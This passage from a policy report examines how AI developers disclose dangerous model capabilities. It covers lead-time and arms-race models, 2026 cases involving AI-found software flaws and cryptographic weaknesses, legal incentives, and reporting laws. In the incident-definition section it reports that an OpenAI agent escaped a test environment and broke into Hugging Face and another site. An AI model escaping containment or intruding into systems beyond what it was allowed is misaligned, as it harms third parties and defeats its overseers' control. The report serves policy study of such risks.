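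| Have DNA companies require a signed certificate stating what a design is for | 8 months | None | Burdens ordinary researchers; needs most DNA companies to take part |
| Screen DNA orders by what a sequence does, not by its resemblance to known threats | 18 months | 10 months | Needs new science |
| Develop vaccines and treatments | 36 months | 28 months | Developers may not know which disease to prepare for |

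The early measures are incomplete, but they can make misuse harder while the slower work continues. The same tool may also help vaccine researchers, which could shorten the time in the last row.

The right number of recipients therefore differs between hacking and biology. In hacking, telling more people is worth the added risk of a leak when thousands of operators can apply a patch. In biology, the agency in charge, the DNA companies and a few research groups do nearly all the useful work, so telling another thousand hospitals would barely shorten D and would make a leak much more likely. But the first report should go out immediately, because the slowest defences need all the time available.

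If no defence exists, the formula gives no reason for disclosure. Defenders never finish, so early warning can't shorten the exposure, and a leak only makes it start sooner. Officials may still need the warning so they can restrict the model or guard it against theft, which lengthens R, but they have no reason to share it with anyone who can't help them do so.

### Can a warning speed up a race?

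Disclosing a capability may also prompt competitors to move faster and take less care. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model this danger as a race between two states to build a powerful military technology. Each state has a research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Every unit of safety reduces the state's performance in the race by one unit. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

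The better performer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)), where "lead" is its advantage in performance and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning. If m is 6, the same lead gives 95%.

If each state can see the other's capability, both cut safety to win when they are close, but when they are far apart the leader can be careful and the other gains little by taking risks. In the extreme case, where the slightest lead settles the race, the leader's level of safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity (how much a state minds losing to its rival), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 allows full safety. A gap of 0.09 reduces safety to 0.1, so the leader's use of the technology would end in disaster nine times out of ten.

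Averaged over all possible capability gaps between states, open information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, unless small leads are very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this ordering reverses at m = 6. A developer that believes the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead for good may think it is in a race where small leads are that decisive.

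Disclosure and secrecy have each sped up a race in the past. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 revealed that the two superpowers were closely matched, and the United States hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted about its production but kept its real numbers secret. American planners believed the United States was far behind, so it built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both effects can occur but not how often.

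One reply to the racing argument, based on the missile race, is that secrecy can also speed up a race, because a rival may imagine a larger lead than exists. Another is that a competitor learns nothing from a report to a coordinator unless somebody passes it on, so the danger comes mainly from leaks and from telling rival developers. A rival that does find out may not be able to respond. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind and not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The same is true when the two states are only moderately hostile.

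Models of racing also leave out the defenders. In the first example above, with a report after one month, suppose the warning spurs rivals to work faster and R falls from 12 months to 9. Defenders are then exposed for one month instead of none, but silence would have left them exposed for nine. As long as defenders hear before attackers get the capability, the warning shortens the exposed period, even if attackers get it sooner as a result. This comparison doesn't include every harm, since a developer in a hurry may also neglect safety in all its other work.

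The racing argument is therefore a good reason to control what competitors learn, but not to keep defenders uninformed. A rival about to publish an equally capable model needs to know which dangerous skill to test for, but not which company found it, what score that company's model achieved or how many months ahead the company is. The coordinator should be most careful with those competitive details when the leading developers are nearly level.

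## Disclosures made in 2026: hacking and code-breaking capabilities

AI developers privately disclosed two kinds of dangerous capability in 2026, and had to improvise much of the procedure. In the spring, Anthropic gave selected companies and US officials early notice of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking capabilities. Starting in the summer, developers also told officials that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. The public learned of the first of those weaknesses in July and the others in November and December.

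### How Anthropic disclosed Mythos's hacking skills

Anthropic was the finder. In the weeks before 7 April 2026, its staff had the model search widely used software for zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that the software's own developers don't know about. It found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and needed no human guidance for nearly all of them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company described three in detail:

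- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it.
- In FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, a 16-year-old flaw sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem.
- In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine.

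Anthropic chose these examples itself, but the maintainers of all three programs have since patched them, which is stronger evidence than a test score.

Many of the companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, had already used the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Anthropic had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, though it didn't say when those talks began. Everyone else, including criminals and hostile governments, learned of the capability from the announcement.

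The capability therefore stayed secret for only a few weeks after the first partners received the model. Defenders got most of their lead time from the restriction on access. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because, as it said in May, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

Anthropic also withheld the details of unfixed flaws. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Outsiders can't recover the description from a well-made hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the information in April.

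The programme started with 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In its initial update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

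Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which let anyone use their code and often depend on volunteers. This work is the best-measured part of the programme because the company published counts for each stage.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated the flaw as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic staff checked it | 1,752 |
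| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked.)

If the rest of the 6,202 proved serious at the same rate as those the checkers examined, there would be nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. Maintainers had patched about one in fifty of them. The count of patches was low partly because it was taken only 45 days after the launch and because some maintainers release patches without announcing them. But Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

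Companies that could repair their own code moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That total isn't limited to serious flaws, so it can't be compared directly with the 75. Still, it suggests that early access to a better model helps less than having someone available to fix the flaws it finds. In the lead-time model, Glasswing shortened the search, which is only the first part of D.

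None of these figures measures how many attacks the programme prevented. A better measure would be the share of affected machines running patched software on the day attackers got an equally capable model. Anthropic has promised more detail once the patches are in wide use.

### Who got access

On 2 June, eight weeks after launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the first group. The new members from those industries had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start.

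Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June. If the shorter estimate was right, the eight weeks the late joiners lost were almost a quarter of the eight months they might have had. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also expected such hacking skills to become broadly available within the year, despite the developers' restrictions. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a joint statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*.

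There was a case for beginning with the largest technology companies. A water company's office computers run on the same operating systems as everyone else's, so Microsoft's fixes protect them too. But Microsoft can't fix the specialised software that runs a pump or a hospital scanner, a gap that the Comcast employees warned of.

The criterion for the second group was also demanding. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A supplier of control software might reach that number through its customers, but a town's water company would not. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools.

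Executive Order 14409, signed on the day of the expansion, lets participating developers select trusted partners together with the government but, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, contains no criteria for choosing them. In October Anthropic moved from invitations towards applications. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, and the Glasswing members are moving into a level called Specialized Access.

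OpenAI responded to the same risk with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate system for cybersecurity work whose release it also restricted. Anthropic had restricted a general-purpose model because of one of its skills, so the public couldn't use it for other purposes either. Restricting a separate system avoids this problem, but only if the version on general sale can't do the same damage. With two restricted-access programmes, an organisation that one developer overlooks may get help from the other. However, attackers need to get past only one company's checks, so the restrictions are only as effective as the laxer programme.

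### The attack on HAWK

Mythos Preview also helped an Anthropic researcher find a much faster way to break HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and gave advance copies of its research to US government and industry partners. In July it published the attack and simultaneously announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The designers later withdrew HAWK, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

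This disclosure almost exactly followed the usual pattern for software vulnerabilities. It was an easy case because HAWK had known designers who could act on the report, and because it was still a candidate for standardization, so nobody had to replace it in millions of machines.

### The published lattice results

Most encryption in use before the 2020s relied on RSA or elliptic curves, both of which a large quantum computer could break. NIST therefore published post-quantum standards in 2024, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both depend on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Both use structured lattices, whose regularity makes the standards more efficient but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

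On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on the work of unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods once the problems are large enough.

An invented example shows why that may have no practical effect. Suppose that breaking a code of size n takes 2ⁿ steps by the old method and 10³⁰⁰ × n² steps by the new one. At size 200, the old method needs about 10⁶⁰ steps and the new one more than 10³⁰⁴. At size 1,100, the old method needs about 10³³¹ and the new one about 10³⁰⁶. The new method is faster at the larger size, but no computer could finish the calculation by either method.

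Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, told ITPro that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two standards (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

Anthropic shared the findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The US government also received drafts. Lyubashevsky and 20 other specialists formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which published an initial assessment the same evening as the papers.

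The group concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't yet know whether any improvement could make the actual standards easier to break. It also found that scaling up the standards, a simple remedy, could add much less security against quantum computers than experts had believed, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains. It advised continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and using hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion. It still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest methods, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in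 unstructured ones.

Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had asked AI laboratories ten days earlier to report attacks that failed as well as those that worked. Reports of failed attacks would be valuable because confidence in a code comes mainly from the effort people have spent failing to break it.

### How rumours overtook the disclosure

The technical review went well, but it didn't stay secret. Word spread among researchers after an MIT workshop on lattices in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to CIRG's new website, which promised a statement on an unspecified subject. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Hours later, a workshop organiser changed the title of a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". The Straits Times'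 *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* says the change added to the speculation.

The same day, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the main paper, posted a hash of its title. Anthropic had used hashes safely in April, but a title is short enough to guess, and Hoskinson had not added random text before hashing it. Other people tested guesses until one matched, and they had the title by the next morning.

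The papers had nothing to do with RSA, which protects much online banking, but by then many people believed that AI had broken it. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Elon Musk said he had heard this "from a few people", and that Anthropic's share price rose 15%. Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claim.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to outsiders like him to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to keep a result with no immediate consequences secret for so long. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) places the blame more on commentators who wouldn't wait. Knodel notes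 the irony that a group set up to give calm advice caused alarm simply by existing.

Kobeissi's criticism is fair with regard to the papers. A sentence stating that they didn't affect RSA wouldn't have helped attackers. But Anthropic couldn't honestly have told the public that everything was fine, because it and OpenAI had been talking to officials since the summer about weaknesses in encryption already in use. And if a company denies every false rumour, people will treat its first refusal to comment as a confirmation. CIRG could avoid this problem by publishing assessments on a regular schedule, so that announcing one wouldn't be news in itself.

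### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about different discoveries. The agencies confirmed that American AI companies had recently disclosed findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and the companies had judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies expected criminals and hostile states to acquire similar AI capabilities, so they wanted faster upgrades. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, they didn't identify the affected systems or give technical requirements.

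A US official confirmed that the warning and Anthropic's papers concerned separate discoveries but wouldn't name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the findings to both OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

The NSA's own advisory sounded more alarming than the statement the NSA had signed with the other agencies. The advisory called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". A security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* said the two documents address different questions. Spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Suppose a diplomat's message has to stay secret for 15 years and an attack becomes practical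 in eight. Anyone who stored the message can then read it seven years too early, even if the diplomat switched to better encryption the day after sending it.

The lead-time model doesn't capture this harm, because it assumes that defenders are safe if they finish before attackers get the capability. When spies are storing messages, each month of delay gives them another month of material. A threat that is neither immediate nor widespread can therefore still justify urgent work by an organisation with long-lived secrets.

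Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed with the American assessment. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He gave no specifics, but said that people needn't worry about their bank accounts and that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

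Whitehouse also considered Britain's timetable sufficient. The NCSC wants organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their highest-priority changes by 1 January 2031, and the whole country is due to finish by 2035. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, called 2031 too late, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. People who haven't seen the discovery can't tell which of them is right, because that depends on what an attack would cost and how quickly that cost is falling.

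### What defenders could do without the details

The NSA told operators of national security systems to list the encryption they use, replace outdated methods and decide what to do about equipment that they can't patch. Its advisory also reinforced an existing requirement that most new equipment they buy from 1 January 2027 resist quantum attacks, The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly backed the government's advice. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes their promise to help other organisations make the change.

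Some of the eight knew more than they could say publicly. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" important and couldn't yet give all the details. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard. Attackers may take this as a clue that the discoveries concern P-256, though it doesn't prove that they do.

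Keeping the details secret hinders defenders less here than it would with Mythos. A software company can't fix a flaw until it knows where the flaw is, but a bank can replace its encryption without knowing how the old method fails, because NIST published the replacements two years earlier. The bank would still need more information to decide which systems to replace first.

Before the November rumours began, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research or confine it to small teams working closely with the agency, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet" (The Standard, *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of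 cracking encryption*).

Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, another CIRG member, argues the opposite, that AI companies must look for weaknesses because adversaries will. This argument is strong for software, where a vendor can often patch a flaw within weeks. But replacing encryption takes years, and somebody has to keep each new attack secret for that long. Small coordinated teams seem a sensible compromise, as long as they include independent cryptographers. A complete pause would protect people only if foreign laboratories were far behind.

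### What was in place and what was improvised

Private notice worked in every case. Anthropic told partners, designers, cryptographers or officials before it published, and both companies took their most sensitive findings to the government. For hacking capabilities, giving defenders early access also worked, on a scale that O'Brien and colleagues had described only in a hypothetical scenario.

The choice of recipients was improvised. Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners itself and corrected the gaps afterwards. Cloudflare received a briefing on the cryptographic discoveries, but the government hasn't published any rule for deciding whether a hospital network or a foreign bank could have one too. Some legislators also felt uninformed. Hours before the lattice papers appeared, two Democratic members of the House asked for a classified briefing with OpenAI, Anthropic and federal agencies,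 according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

Anthropic's policy set a 90-day deadline for individual software flaws, and governments had dates for replacing old encryption, but nobody has announced when the undisclosed discoveries will become public or who will decide. Publishing them before most systems have changed would help attackers. Setting a date for an independent review would be safer, and would stop the secrecy from continuing by default.

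There was no standing coordinator either. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing. The NSA acted as coordinator for cryptography, although it has a conflict of interest because it also breaks foreign codes. CIRG has no such conflict, but according to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, its website doesn't explain how it will choose cases or whether it has any formal authority. It may therefore be unable to insist on seeing the discoveries that most need an outside check.

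## What makes developers report or stay silent

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily told the US government in 2026 that their models had found weaknesses in encryption, though no American law required them to. Another developer might have kept quiet without bad intent, because a report can expose trade secrets, supply evidence for a lawsuit or give an unfriendly official grounds to act against the company.

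### Trade secrets and reputation

Test results show where a model is strong, which rivals would like to know. In the United States, anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A coordinator could therefore strengthen a developer's claim to the exemption by printing that promise on its reporting form.

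The exemption blocks a competitor's records request, but it doesn't stop a careless official from passing a report on. Handling labels are meant to prevent that. The Traffic Light Protocol relies on trust, which failed in the PHP case. Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, a Department of Homeland Security label, has legal force. It keeps a company's submission out of public-records requests and civil lawsuits, and regulators can't base a penalty on it. A finding that a model can attack water plants might qualify, but one about designing viruses fits the label less well.

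A developer could also sign an information-sharing and access agreement, a type of contract the same department already uses. The developer would promise accurate and complete reports, and the agency would promise to use them only for agreed purposes, keep them from competitors and report any breach. This needs no new law, but a contract with one agency doesn't bind the others.

Reputation is harder to protect. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on advanced AI, would have the Commerce Department send Congress only anonymised, combined figures on incidents each year. But with so few companies at the frontier, readers could often guess which one was involved. A developer might worry less about embarrassment if its competitors had to report as well.

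### Lawsuits and the 2015 information-sharing law

If a model helps somebody attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers will ask what the developer knew beforehand. An earlier warning to the government would be evidence of what the developer knew, so the developer's own lawyers may advise against sending one.

Remedies are usually modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the act lets companies exchange cybersecurity information without antitrust liability, exempts what they share from public-records requests, and preserves their trade-secret rights and legal privilege. It also limits what federal agencies can do with the information.

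These protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as the address of a server that attackers use or a rule for blocking it. A statement that a new model can design biological viruses is neither. Even a statement about a model's general hacking skill fits poorly, because it doesn't describe a particular threat. Congress would have to write new protections for capability reports.

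The 2015 act is also close to expiry. It lapsed in October 2025 and again early in 2026, and Congress has kept reviving it for short periods. It now runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version when an industry coalition wrote in November. Unless Congress acts, companies that share software flaws after 11 December may lack the protection they have now. Industry associations told House leaders that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse depends on the act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

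Any new protection should cover the act of reporting and not the harm the model causes. Otherwise a developer could file a warning, release the model anyway and leave the victims unable to sue.

### Competition law and classified information

Developers that exchange test results with rivals risk breaking competition law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing cyber threat information would not normally raise antitrust problems. That assurance is harder to apply to capability test results because, unlike an attacker's server address, they describe a competitor's product.

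Congress could create an antitrust safe harbour, a rule that shields defined kinds of information sharing between developers from prosecution. It could cover information about a dangerous capability and the test that revealed it, but exclude prices, launch dates and training methods. Until then, developers can avoid most of the antitrust risk by reporting to a government coordinator, because that doesn't involve an arrangement with a rival.

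Nuclear findings create a different legal risk. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it exists, whoever produces it. A model might produce information that its developer has no right to possess, and an employee who emailed it to a coordinator could be committing a crime. No court has settled how the law applies to a model's output. Developers can also break the law by checking other findings, for example by making a banned drug, which is the surest way to confirm that a model's recipe for it works.

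One solution is for officials with security clearances to run the test. Anthropic has worked this way with the National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024. The developer's report could then name the subject and ask for a test, leaving out the model's answers.

### Non-disclosure agreements and whistleblowers

When a company stays silent, its employees and contractors may be the only people who can report, and many of them have signed non-disclosure agreements. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who expose illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Capability reporting has the same problem, because it is legal to train a model that turns out to be good at hacking.

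California partly closed this gap with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks and lets those employees sue (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Once an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. It doesn't cover outside evaluators or an engineer on another team who sees an alarming result.

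The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would protect more people than California's law but fewer kinds of reports. It covers independent contractors as well as employees, but only when they report violations of federal AI law, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. To protect capability disclosure, Congress would need to combine the draft's coverage of contractors with California's wider range of protected reports. It should also make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against anyone who reports to the coordinator. That exception could be limited to confidential reports, so that companies could still stop staff from publishing an attack method.

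### Political retaliation

In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about contract terms rather than disclosure, but it showed developers that officials would use a national-security power against a company that displeased them.

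The US government's suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June was closer to what a reporting company might fear. The government imposed the suspension through export controls and had lifted them by the start of July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A developer deciding whether to report an alarming result could reasonably expect the same treatment.

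The FRONTIER Act would limit this power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

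Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed in October 2026, goes further by requiring the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But neither text, as these summaries describe it, would prevent the Pentagon from refusing to buy from a company, so a developer with large government contracts could still lose business by annoying officials.

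### Legal duties to report

Governments can also legally require developers to report. The table separates duties to report capabilities or risk assessments, which can give defenders advance warning, from duties to report incidents after they happen. The penalties listed are maximums.

| Law and its status in December 2026 | Who must report | Capabilities or risk assessments | Incidents | Penalty |
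|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, section 4.2: revoked January 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety-test results and security measures, to the Commerce Department, on an ongoing basis | No separate duty | $10,000, a year in prison or both |
| EU AI Act: in force | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | To the European Commission: notice within two weeks that a model qualifies. Under the Code of Practice, also a full risk report by the time of release | To the Commission's AI Office without undue delay; under the Code, within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
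| California's SB 53: in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; quarterly summaries only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Summaries of risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months | To the same office within 15 days; within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act: signed, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework | To a new state office within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
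| FRONTIER Act: a bill | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; quarterly summaries only from those that also pass revenue and spending tests | Summaries of risks from internal use, to the Commerce Department, usually every three months | To the Commerce Department within 72 hours; to law enforcement within 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation per day |

President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (White House, 2023) came closest to compulsory capability disclosure in the United States. The reporting duty in Section 4.2 covered training plans, the protection of model weights and the results of adversarial tests. Developers couldn't escape this duty by adding safeguards, because the order still counted a model as dual-use if it had safeguards meant to block its dangerous abilities.

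The order's legal basis was weak, however. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Earlier administrations had used that power mainly for limited surveys of defence suppliers, so companies might have challenged a permanent reporting system in court. The Commerce Department hadn't finished its detailed rules when President Trump revoked the order.

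The EU has the strongest duty in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance. For each model, developers that sign it send the AI Office a report that includes test results and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in another way. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to impose fines from August 2026.

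The European report is designed mainly to show a regulator that a developer is managing its risks. Developers can submit it as late as the day of release, so defenders may get no lead time even if the AI Office passes it on.

California's quarterly summaries can arrive earlier, because they cover models the developer is using internally. But they go to an emergency-management agency that doesn't test AI models. The information in a summary may also be almost three months old when it arrives, and the law lets a developer propose a different schedule.

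### What counts as an incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least one other site. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. This event would count under some of the laws and bills but not others.

The break-in probably falls below California's threshold, because the state counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend a wider definition that would include break-ins like this one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and require independent safety testing throughout training, development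 and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They don't yet have the force of law.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, used a broader test. It covered certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed. The Senate's later text adopts California's term "critical safety incident" and closely follows its definition of catastrophic risk. Sharing terms with California makes compliance easier, but the early wording was closer to a warning system.

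The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, would not cover it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would probably cover a loss of control that hurt no one, because it includes any loss of control of a frontier model and doesn't require injury. The 72-hour deadline would start when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. That is clearer than California's law, which starts its deadline when a developer "discovers" an incident but doesn't define the word.

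The encryption findings fit none of these definitions, because nobody stole a model, lost control of one or suffered harm, and no model deceived its developer. The FRONTIER Act would not require a developer to report such a finding within 72 hours, though it might appear in a quarterly summary if the developer considered it a catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act draft and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

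The main obstacle is the bill's effect on state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and would displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its sweeping override of state laws would do more harm than good. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep stricter state laws, but she hadn't released the full text a week later. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then decide what replaces it.

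Anthropic's draft would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Under the framework behind it, the rules would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. This duty would apply before any incident occurred, but only to risks of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

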